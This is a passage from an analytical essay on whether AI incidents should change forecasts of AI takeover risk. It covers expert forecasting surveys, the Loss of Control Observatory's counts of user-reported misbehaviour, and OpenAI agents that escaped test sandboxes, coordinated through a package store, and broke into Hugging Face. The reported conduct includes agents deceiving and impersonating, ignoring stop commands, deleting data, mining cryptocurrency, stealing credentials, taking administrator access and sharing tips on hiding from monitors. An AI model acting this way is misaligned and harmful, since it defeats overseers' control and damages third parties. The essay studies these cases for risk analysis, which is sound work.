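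| Administrative disempowerment, by 2030 | Experts | 37% | 1.9 | 1.26% |
| | Superforecasters | 16% | 13.4 | 3.55% |
| A leading lab's AI behaves deceptively, by 2030 | Experts | 66% | 1.1 | 0.85% |
| | Superforecasters | 32% | 3.2 | 0.98% |
| AI kills over a million people and the response fails, by 2050 | Superforecasters | 6% | 23.2 | 6.34% |

The 13.4 comes almost entirely from the superforecaster in the example, whose estimate would rise a hundredfold. The other seven would on average hardly change their estimates, and without the outlier the question's score falls from 3.55% to about 0.5%. The outlier's own answers gave the question a score of 25%, but when the same person had answered it in a minute about two months earlier, the score was 1.8%. The 6.34% for mass deaths also depends heavily on one strong opinion. The power-seeking question has a lower score among superforecasters,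 but the score is more robust. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the answers, it scored higher than the other long-range questions 87% of the time.

For the experts, neither warning shot mattered as much as whether anyone will have built an aligned general AI by 2070, which scored 14.71%.

### The expert forecast in both directions

For the power-seeking question, the study also reports that the experts would, on average, multiply their estimate by 0.6 if the event did not happen. Starting from 17%, a shutdown would raise the estimate to about 24%, and reaching 2050 without one would lower it to about 10%. Weighting these by the 54% chance of a shutdown and the 46% chance of none gives 17.5%, close to the starting point, as the rule in the previous section requires. The rise corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.5.

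The experts' multiplier is small partly because they expected the event. An event that forecasters give a 54% chance can multiply their estimate of the risk by at most 1.85, because at that point all of the risk lies in worlds where the event happens. Forecasters often exceeded this limit at first, giving answers in which extinction together with the event was more likely than extinction overall, and the survey prompted them to revise.

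Seven of the superforecasters later considered four events together: the two warning shots, the mass deaths with a failed response, and expert agreement that small groups could soon afford to make a pathogen capable of causing extinction. Their average estimate would fall to 0.3 times its starting value if none of the four happened and rise to 10.7 times that value if all four did.

An incident that worries both groups may not bring their estimates closer together. With the average multipliers, a shutdown would raise the superforecasters' estimate from 0.25% to 0.6% and the experts' from 17% to 24%. The superforecasters' estimate would rise more in proportion, but the gap between the groups would grow from about 17 percentage points to about 23.

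These numbers are weak evidence for how much an incident should change anyone's forecast. Only five experts answered each of the two warning-shot questions, in 2023, before AI agents were widely used. None of the differences between the questions' average scores was statistically significant. For the questions with a 2030 deadline, the correlation between the superforecasters' one-minute and 20-minute scores was close to zero. There is little evidence that anyone can forecast accurately several decades ahead, or that people are good at conditional forecasts. The study is more useful as a record of which events people thought would matter, and in which direction.

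### Whether anything in 2026 counted

The break-in at Hugging Face fits the hacking item in the power-seeking question. But the wording also requires that the developer tried to disable or destroy the AI system. If OpenAI stopped the agents involved but kept using the model behind them, that would probably not meet this requirement.

A later case falls short for a similar reason. In October 2026 Anthropic reported unintended actions by its model Claude, including a false tip to Philadelphia police about an unsolved homicide, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Anthropic responded by cutting its internal evaluations off from the live internet, which restricts what the model can reach during tests but leaves it running.

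So neither event clearly met the power-seeking wording, though a lenient judge might say the first did. Both fell far short of the thresholds for administrative disempowerment.

The question about deception is a closer match. Its conditions would be met if, for example, a top lab publicly reported that one of its most advanced systems had behaved deceptively, and a false tip to the police might well qualify. The experts thought this was the most likely of the warning shots and expected it to raise their estimate by only about a tenth, from 17% to roughly 18%. The superforecasters expected their estimate to triple but stay below 1%.

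Even if the power-seeking question clearly resolved yes, that would not justify multiplying everyone's estimate by the figures in the table. The events that count for that question range from using too much computing power to seizing weapons, and the first to happen will probably be near the mild end. A forecaster who gave a multiplier of 1.4 may have been picturing something worse. The deadline also matters, because learning that a shutdown happened in 2026 is different from learning only that one happened before 2050.

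### What an incident reveals and how people respond

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary was surprised that the experts thought extinction more than twice as likely with a warning shot as without one. The reader couldn't see why they were so confident that people's response to a warning shot would not reduce the risk enough to outweigh the bad news.

The researchers replied that few experts had answered, and that being locked out of bank accounts or elections might not provoke a useful reaction. They added that a different kind of warning shot had the opposite effect in their other project.

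For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people who disagreed about AI work together for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, and the 11 concerned participants were all domain experts. They read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for events by 2030 that would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the arguments they had heard had not caused the change.

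One question was about "escalating warning shots", in which AI kills many people or does great damage. If these happened, the concerned group would *lower* its estimate of the risk of catastrophe, mostly because it expected people to react. The group overlapped substantially with the experts in *Conditional Trees*, whose estimates would rise after administrative disempowerment. The results may differ because the events were different, or just because few people answered.

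A conditional forecast gives only the net effect of what an incident reveals about the risk and how much the response reduces that risk. Suppose an incident would double an expert's estimate from 17% to 34% if nobody changed course. If the expert expects the response to cut the risk by 30%, the estimate ends up at about 24%. If the expert expects a 50% cut, the two effects cancel and the estimate returns to 17%. If the expert expects a 60% cut, the estimate falls to about 14%, which is lower than before the incident, even though the incident revealed just as much danger in every case.

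A forecaster whose estimate wouldn't change may therefore think that an incident would reveal nothing, or that it would be very alarming but people would deal with it. Forecasters with these two views would disagree about how dangerous current AI is, and would react very differently if the incident happened and governments did nothing.

Researchers can separate these views by specifying the response in the question. The mass-death question does this by requiring a panel of experts to judge that, two years later, the world has reduced the chance of a similar event by less than 10%. This condition excludes cases where people learn from the disaster, which helps explain why the question's multiplier is so high. The expert who proposed the administrative disempowerment question also described an insufficient response, but the researchers left this out of the final wording, so forecasters had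 to guess how people would respond.

Prediction platforms have since put some of these questions to the public. In May 2026, *Conditional on the following events*, a play-money market on Manifold, put the chance of extinction after an AI-caused catastrophe at 66% if the response is insufficient and 4% if it is adequate. Only two people had traded in it, so the numbers are weak evidence, but they show how much a forecast can depend on the response. On Metaculus, the combined forecast of 22 people for *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024) gave a 69% chance that the policy response would be insufficient.

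If escalating warning shots would lower the concerned group's estimate, then a future without them must raise it. This resembles Warren's argument about sabotage but doesn't depend on a hidden plan. The concerned forecasters can accept that a period without warning shots is some evidence of safety and still think it leaves people less prepared.

Sceptics said that the development of lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking by AI would move them most. They were typically unpersuaded by theoretical arguments but willing to update on real cases. The concerned group cared more about progress in alignment research. One of the best questions for bringing the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar body would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics would become more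 worried if it did, and the concerned group would be reassured if it didn't. Even so, the researchers expected the answer to close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between the groups.

### Estimates before and after July 2026

The cleanest test would be to ask the same people the same question before and after a real incident. No panel or platform appears to have published such a comparison for the July break-in.

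The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* provides a good baseline. It reports a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public that closed on 10 June 2026. Respondents estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and 5% and 10% if it is rapid. Some forecasters doubted that harm would reach that level because they expected earlier warning events to lead to protective rules, so their estimates already included some response to warning shots.

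The median expert also gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. People who already expect an event that severe have little reason to change their minds because of a break-in that killed nobody.

The institute's next survey, described in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, was about the benefits of AI. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes a dashboard the institute launched in September, on which AI models forecast catastrophic risks in close to real time. The dashboard could show how such forecasts react to later incidents, but it began too late to track the forecasts through July.

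Public forecasting questions don't show how much a warning shot would change anyone's estimate of takeover risk. Metaculus' *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down due to exhibiting power-seeking behavior?* stood at 70% with 12 forecasters in October 2024, and the same question on Manifold stood at 66% in May 2025. Manifold's *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?* covers the right period and was at 18% in December 2025, but it measures how AI developers respond to an incident, not whether anyone's estimate of the risk went up. To count as a warning shot, a single event must lead at least two developers, from a list including OpenAI and Google, to sharply shift their efforts towards alignment.

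Even a proper comparison might not detect an effect. The experts' factor of 1.4 would raise an estimate from 2% to only 2.8%, a change that is easy to miss when people answer in round numbers. Estimates also change for other reasons. Between July 2023 and early 2024, two of the superforecasters in *Conditional Trees* roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk. The researchers thought this might reflect either events in the meantime or the exercise of thinking through the scenarios.

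## User reports of misbehaving AI: what a count of small incidents can show

The Forecasting Research Institute asked people what rare and serious events would mean if they happened. Small incidents provide a different kind of evidence because they are common enough to count. One count comes from the Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The Observatory collects posts in which people show an AI system lying to them, ignoring their instructions or getting round a restriction.

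### How the Observatory finds and scores incidents

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) describe the method and the first five months of results in *Scheming in the wild*. They looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for related behaviour that might be misaligned but not covert, or covert but not misaligned.

The researchers searched X (formerly Twitter) for posts between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, used a word suggesting either scheming or shock, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. The useful images are mostly screenshots of conversations. The search produced 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model, instructed to keep doubtful posts, discarded 94.6% of them and left 183,420. The paper's abstract calls these transcripts, but at this stage nobody had established that they showed incidents.

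A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read each remaining post with its images and scored it from 0 to 9. It was instructed to choose the lower score when unsure and to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors. Excluding experiments, only 895 posts scored 5 or more, and merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

| Score | What it requires | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Clear evidence that makes a mundane explanation less likely, but partial, minor or of doubtful credibility | 516 |
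| 6 | Strong evidence of behaviour that is limited in scope or severity | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence of behaviour that is significantly misaligned or notably covert | 29 |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe, more clearly strategic, or both misaligned and covert | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious behaviour that is both strategic and covert | 0 |

No incident reached the top of the scale, and 74% received the lowest qualifying score. The scale mostly measures the strength of the evidence rather than the amount of harm, so a small lie with a complete transcript can score higher than a lost database that its owner described vaguely.

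To check the scoring, two experts and nine models rated the same 52 posts. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Opus 4.6's agreement with the experts' joint scores was slightly higher, at 0.77. The model therefore seems to rate posts about as well as an expert does, but even an expert can't tell from a screenshot alone whether it is genuine or what the user typed earlier.

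The monthly count rose 4.9-fold, from 65 incidents at the start of the period to 319 at the end. Later figures come from press coverage of a report the centre published on 28 August 2026. The Observatory recorded 158 incidents in June, 306 in July and 1,664 in total by 9 August, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026) gives the total as more than 1,600 for 2026 alone, though that total may include the last months of 2025. The Observatory appears to have published no newer figures.

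The record high in that headline is only 8% above the previous peak, a difference small enough for chance to explain. The Observatory logged 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with 10.5 at the March peak. Between those peaks, the rate fell by half, to about 5.3 a day in June.

### What users reported

According to the takeover argument, AI systems will tend to acquire resources, resist control and deceive their operators, and the posts contain mild versions of all three. One operator revoked an agent's access to the chat service Discord, and the agent kept posting through another agent's account. An agent running on OpenClaw, a free framework that can give a language model access to somebody's email and files, deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. Another agent failed to start the Claude model its user had asked for and impersonated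 that model for seven hours.

Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports a later case. An Australian gym member's OpenClaw agent, without its user's knowledge, removed another member from the waiting list for a popular morning class so that its user could have the place. The agent later apologised but could not put the other person back.

In most of these cases the agent was trying to finish a job, or to look as if it had. One report comes fairly close to a more worrying pattern, in which an agent collects access its task doesn't need. A user told an agent to fetch a verification code, but it instead ignored several commands to stop, opened its own email account and began to obtain a key for automated access to the service. Even this agent may have been trying to finish its task, since an inbox is useful for receiving a code.

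The most damaging incidents are also the hardest to blame on bad goals. A coding agent at Amazon Web Services decided to delete and rebuild an environment, which caused a 13-hour outage. A Google agent, asked to clear a cache, wiped a drive that held years of photographs and client work. An agent in charge of a cryptocurrency treasury gave about $270,000 of tokens to a stranger who had asked for a tiny fraction of that. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that misunderstanding, poor foresight or gullibility may explain such cases better than scheming. These agents resemble the employee in Carlsmith's comparison who gives a bad presentation. Adding up their damage would therefore provide little evidence about the premise on harmful power-seeking, which concerns losses caused by faulty objectives.

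### The agent that attacked a maintainer

The only incident with a score of 8 took place in February 2026. An agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, rejected the proposal. As the developer Simon Willison (2026) noted at the time, the agent replied with a link to a blog post in which it accused Shambaugh of prejudice.

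On its face, this fits the takeover argument quite well. A person was blocking an agent's goal, and the agent pressured that person, apparently without anybody telling it to. Shaffer Shane and colleagues thought strategic misalignment was a better explanation than malicious prompting.

Shambaugh reported in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the operator then came forward anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to open-source scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw in a sandbox and had its own accounts. The operator switched it between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything it did.

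The operator supervised the agent very little. Most of the operator's messages were as brief as "Respond how you want", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer*. The operator denied starting the attack or reading the post before it was published. When the agent mentioned negative feedback, the operator allegedly told it only to act more professionally. The agent kept running for six days after the post appeared.

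The agent also had a personality file, written in plain English and without the usual tricks for getting around a model's safety training. Slashdot quoted Shambaugh as saying that the file was "primed for drama" and that the agent had responded to the rejection in keeping with it. Shambaugh estimated a 5% chance that a human had posed as the AI.

The disagreement between Shambaugh and the researchers matters because it bears on what caused the attack. If the agent was acting out the character in its file, the attack came from careless instructions, but if it attacked Shambaugh in spite of its instructions, one would look for the cause in goals it had picked up during training. The operator seems not to have asked for an attack. But a combative character, a blog and permission to respond freely are enough to explain an angry post about a rejection, especially from a language model trained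 on many such posts. The agent need not have had any goal more ambitious than getting some code accepted.

The agent posted the link where Shambaugh was sure to see it, so the attack was not covert either. The highest-scoring incident in the study therefore does not meet the study's own definition of scheming.

The likelihood ratio for the escalation premise is probably close to 1, since an agent with this file and this much freedom might well have written the post whether or not AI power-seeking tends to grow. The episode is somewhat better evidence that alignment is difficult, because developers generally train their models not to harass people, and a plain-text description of a character seems to have been enough to undo that training.

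### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

Careless instructions are a less obvious explanation for what happened during the training of ROME, a coding agent from a team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and training strengthens the ones that lead to a high score. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes a set-up in which one system ran the training, another ran the sandboxes where the agent practised, and a third managed the tool output that the model received.

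During training, a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the team's servers. The team first suspected a configuration error or an intruder, but then matched the traffic to times when the agent was using its tools. The agent had been mining cryptocurrency on processors the team meant for training, although no task included instructions to do so.

ROME's coin mining fits the theory of instrumental convergence rather badly, even though it looks like a textbook case of an AI acquiring resources. The coins had no obvious use, because training rewarded ROME for completing tasks and coins would help with that only if it could spend them. The mining also used computing power that ROME's own training needed.

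More mundane explanations are possible. Reinforcement learning makes a model try an enormous number of actions, and its training text would have included instructions for setting up mining software. If the sandbox allowed mining and it didn't lower the agent's score, nothing in the training would have discouraged it. Mining software might also have been hidden in the files for one of the tasks. It would help to know whose wallet received the coins and whether the agent mined more often as training went on. A steady increase would suggest that mining somehow earned reward, while a low, constant rate would look more like random exploration.

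The sandbox did not contain ROME, and a firewall, rather than the people watching the training, raised the alarm. These failures of the developers' methods are some evidence of how difficult alignment is, even if ROME never had a plan. The Observatory's method would exclude the episode because it happened during training, not in ordinary use.

### Why the number of reports rose

A rising count of incidents could mean that AI systems are becoming worse behaved, but three things multiply together to produce it:

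reported incidents = tasks given to AI × chance of misbehaviour per task × chance that somebody notices and posts it

Only the middle term is evidence about alignment, and the Observatory can't measure it separately.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to allow for growing attention. Between the first month and the last, posts that passed the first filter increased by a factor of 1.7, and posts that combined AI with any negative reaction increased by a factor of 1.3. Dividing 4.9 by 1.7 leaves a factor of about 2.9 that general interest doesn't explain. This correction is sensible but probably incomplete. When a few screenshots of lying agents spread widely, other users learn what to look for and what to capture, which would improve the quality of the evidence as well as increase the number of posts. A better screenshot can raise an incident's score from 4 to 5, which is high enough for it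 to be counted.

Growth in use alone could account for the remaining factor. If people gave agents 2.9 times as many tasks in February and March as in October and November, the count would rise by that much with no change in how the models behave. Such an increase is plausible because OpenClaw and several new coding models were released during the period. Nobody outside the companies knows the number of tasks. The 319 incidents would be about one in 31,000 tasks if there were 10 million tasks a month, and about one in 3 million if there were a billion.

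More capable tools also make an old fault more visible. An agent that ignores an instruction can delete all the email in a mailbox, whereas a chatbot that does the same produces an unwanted paragraph. Rick Claypool of the campaign group Public Citizen told Common Dreams (2026) that exaggerated marketing leads people to use AI for increasingly risky tasks. If so, the number of incidents could rise even while each new model follows instructions better than the last.

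The fall between March and June is hard to explain by the models' goals. Developers did not make their models less capable that spring. They might have fixed a common fault, but that would not explain the July rise. Changes in use, attention or the Observatory's data could have halved the count in three months and then doubled it in one. The break-in at Hugging Face, also in July, may have prompted people to watch their agents more closely.

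Selection affects which incidents appear as well as how many. The search terms include expressions of shock, and users are more likely to post something funny or alarming than a dull failure. Most of this year's posts came from software developers, so coding agents dominate the reports. Most importantly, users can report only the deception they notice, so a collection of user reports largely excludes successful deception, which is the behaviour that Bostrom's treacherous turn is about.

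Other counts suggest that many incidents go unreported. The AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news stories, added 148 incidents from May to July 2026 (Atherton 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*), while the Observatory found 464 in June and July alone. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, according to an Axios story cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

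The posts establish that several kinds of behaviour seen in laboratory tests also occur in ordinary use. This is good evidence against some critics' claim that researchers produced such behaviour by contriving the tests, because hundreds of users reported it without trying to produce it. We learn much less from the number of posts, because so many people use AI that a few hundred striking screenshots a month are likely whether or not a takeover is likely.

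### From small accidents to large ones

Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their reports to reports of near misses in aviation, which can expose a fault before it kills anybody. The comparison works only if small and large accidents have the same causes, and specialists in workplace safety have argued about whether they do for most of a century.

In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. People usually draw these numbers as a pyramid. In 1969 Frank Bird analysed about 1.75 million accident reports and found a similar pattern, with 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses for every serious injury. Many managers concluded that preventing accidents at the base of the pyramid would prevent a proportionate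 number at the top.

There is no reason to think Heinrich's ratio applies to AI, where it would imply about five major accidents for 1,600 harmless incidents. Critics doubt that it holds even in factories. The safety engineer Fred Manuele argued that nobody can check Heinrich's figures, because the original records are lost, and that severe accidents often have different causes from minor ones. For example, a wet floor can make a worker slip without making an explosion more likely.

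An explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people in 2005. An independent panel led by James Baker found that BP had mistaken its falling rate of personal injuries for a sign that its refineries were running safely. AI companies could make the same mistake. AI systems that invent test results or delete emails are bad for customers, so developers will work to reduce these incidents. They may succeed without learning anything about whether a more capable system would seek power.

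Nuclear regulators use a method that doesn't assume a fixed ratio. In precursor analysis, engineers start from a fault that really occurred, identify the safeguards that still stood between it and damage to the reactor core, and estimate the chance that all of those would have failed too. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done this since 1979, and it treats an event as a precursor if the chance is at least one in a million. For each type of event,

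rate of severe accidents = rate of small events × chance that one grows

Suppose a plant has 100 minor faults a year, each with a one in 100,000 chance of leading to core damage, and one more serious fault with a one in 100 chance. The minor faults together add 0.001 expected core damage accidents a year, and the serious fault adds 0.01. A count of 101 faults would not show that one of them accounts for about 90% of the risk.

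In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. They found the fault after about 20 minutes. The reactor was at only 9% power and suffered no damage. In March 1979 almost the same sequence began at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, with the reactor near full power. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted. In a simple count of incidents, Davis-Besse would have been one more fault in which nobody was hurt.

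For AI, the Observatory supplies a rough version of the first number in the formula, but nobody has the second. Some researchers have started work on the second by assessing how hard an incident was to stop. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, rates an incident's persistence separately from its severity. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* grades 44 cases by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop them. Eighteen come from METR's own tests of AI models. Another 24 come from documents published by AI companies, and METR believes most of these 24 happened during real use. No agent in the 44 cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence.

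By this standard, Rathbun was not close to getting out of control. Its operator could apparently have switched it off at any time but left it on for six days. The user of the agent that deleted emails could also shut down the system it ran on. Being able to shut an agent down makes the chance of escalation low, but it's hard to say how low. Reactor engineers have decades of data on how often valves and pumps fail, but there are no comparable figures for how often a distracted person notices what an agent is doing.

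Engineers can often treat a reactor's safeguards as failing more or less independently, with special allowance for shared causes such as a fire. For example, a valve is usually no more likely to stick when the backup pump is out of service. But a sufficiently capable agent with bad goals might wait to act until a safeguard was down, and then multiplying the separate chances of failure would make the risk look far too small.

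### What 1,600 incidents without escalation rule out

Even without a model of the safeguards, the record sets a limit. None of the roughly 1,600 incidents is known to have grown into something that people couldn't stop. Assume that each had the same chance p of doing so and that they were independent. The chance that none of n incidents escalates is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set this equal to 5%:

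(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Here it gives 3/1,600, or about 0.19%. If the true chance were that high, we would expect three escalations in the next 1,600 incidents. At the rate of early August, that many incidents would occur in less than five months.

The 0.19% is an upper limit, and the true chance may be far smaller. The table compares some possibilities.

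| Chance that an incident escalates | Chance of no escalation in 1,600 | Escalations expected in the next 1,600 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.00001% | 16 |
| 1 in 533 | 5% | 3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 85% | 0.16 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 98% | 0.016 |

The record all but rules out a 1 in 100 chance that an incident escalates, so anyone who expected ordinary misbehaviour by today's agents to get out of control fairly often was wrong. But it barely distinguishes a chance of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 100,000. The record is about 0.87 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, although the higher rate implies ten times as many escalations.

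The incidents are not independent, because many agents run on the same few models. If 12 models account for all 1,600 incidents, and whether an incident escalates depends entirely on the model, then the record amounts to 12 trials and the upper limit rises from 0.19% to about 22%.

It is even harder to defend the assumption that the chance of escalation stays constant. The takeover argument concerns systems more capable than those in the sample, and it implies that the chance rises with capability. If the chance is now 1 in 100,000 per incident, the first 1,600 incidents would produce an expected 0.016 escalations. If agents later become ten times as likely to escalate and cause ten times as many incidents, the next batch would produce an expected 1.6. The first batch would almost certainly contain no escalations, whether or not the chance later rose.

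The chance could also fall, if developers fix the faults that users report or people stop giving agents access to things they can't risk losing. The total could be 1,600 whether the chance was rising or falling. To detect a change before an incident escalates, the Observatory would have to sort incidents by how many safeguards were left when each one stopped, as nuclear regulators do.

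## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

There is far more evidence about the break-in at Hugging Face than about any incident that users have posted online. OpenAI released a technical report on 26 August 2026, and three outside researchers released their own account the same day. Both draw on the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, so they give some idea of why the agents acted as they did.

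The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. An agent passes by retrieving a flag, a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes without internet access and intended each agent to work alone. But agents sometimes need to install software, so the sandboxes could reach an internal store of software packages, which was itself connected to the internet.

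### Warning signs from May

The behaviour first appeared in training, on tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from linked documents that it couldn't open without the internet. After a long search for a workaround, it tried to get online through the package store, but failed. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file of protein data thought agents in other sandboxes might have it, so it left a note in the store asking them to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. By 26 May, agents were reaching the internet through the store, partly thanks to tips on the board.

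In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

Around the same time, other OpenAI agents took over part of DseWiki, a largely inactive public German-language wiki about programming. According to Willison's timeline, they began posting on 24 May. A moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and cleaned them up, but from 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. They responded to the moderator's page deletions by making backup copies. The activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief return at the start of July.

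*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the pages held tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. According to Fortune (2026), researchers believe the agents that used the wiki were separate from the ones that attacked Hugging Face, and the wiki agents had permission to use the web. They had been assigned ordinary web searches and had not escaped from a sandbox.

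On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator access to the package store. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside its research network. Staff traced the scanning to the ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the store as a message board, but advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. The run continued for another week, until the agents' traffic crashed the store on 4 July. OpenAI then discovered that agents had taken administrator control. It fixed the vulnerability they had used and rebuilt the store, which erased the messages. It resumed the tests on 7 July.

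OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for the response in July did not know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered. This is a little surprising, since its on-call staff had identified a message board on 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that the company had missed and failed to act on several warnings.

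OpenAI had at least three chances to prevent the break-in, in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, and probably a fourth when it found the agents on the wiki. Its staff acted on 5 July, but they treated the problem as a hole in the package store and resumed the same test with the same research model. Carlsmith expected warning shots to prompt a response, but the people at OpenAI who saw the early signs either did not pass them on or did not recognise what they meant.

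### From a request for help to a break-in

Agents regained access to the internet within hours of the restart. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help in the rebuilt store. More than 50 agents joined the new message board within a few hours. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

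On 9 July, agents took control of a computing environment that a customer was renting from the cloud company Modal, and they later used it as a base. On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the public internet and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent extracted internal data from one of Hugging Face's servers, including the company's own credentials. By late afternoon, agents were running their own commands on the company's servers. In less than 13 hours, they went from one server process to administrator-level access in several parts of its infrastructure. They ran code on 41 server processes and copied four private code repositories and some private data.

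At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including every agent that METR identified as a main coordinator of the attack. METR thinks an outside process probably ended them but doesn't know what it was. The event that limited the attack most may therefore have been an accident. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Agents went on to attack OpenAI's own research systems, and by 19 July they had full administrator access to one of its computing clusters. An alert that day led OpenAI to investigate, eight days after its agents first got into Hugging Face. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI had contacted it the next day as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and realised the two companies were probably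 investigating the same attack. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

OpenAI already had a monitoring system that read models' chains of thought, but had not applied it to these tests. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

The July disclosure left out the wiki incident, which OpenAI confirmed only in September, after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, and said that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. According to Nolan, two members of Congress asked OpenAI after the break-in whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them said OpenAI had refused to answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, argues that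 OpenAI knew about the wiki before the break-in, because visitors from OpenAI's network came to the site just before the agents stopped posting.

The break-in did lead to changes at OpenAI. By late August, it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it improved security, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. These measures, which came after the public disclosure, are part of the response effect. The wiki shows that OpenAI could learn of a similar incident and keep it private, in which case outsiders could not respond.

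### The outside inquiry and its limits

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the inquiry with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI under control. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI limited the period they could examine to 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all their data came from 7 July onwards. This excluded the signs in training, the wiki and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The inquiry's scope also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response.

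The researchers did not examine whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, which is probably the most important question about the episode for the escalation premise.

METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and METR believes that the report indicates wherever OpenAI removed something important. METR also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future affected some of its drafting and editing decisions. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access. He wanted dozens of fully independent people to investigate for as long as they needed.

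The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of words long, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. These AI readers made errors that the researchers took some time to notice, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. One of their summaries did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description. METR could not rule out that the model had misled it on purpose.

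These limits affect some findings more than others. The counts of agents and messages come from fairly simple text searches, and the researchers checked that they had traced well over 95% of the activity on the board. Findings about motives and deception depend much more on the judgement of an AI model that the researchers describe as unreliable.

### A grader that did not exist

Most of the trouble began with tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved. Before the break-in, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks fit that description. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to appear there as a solved one.

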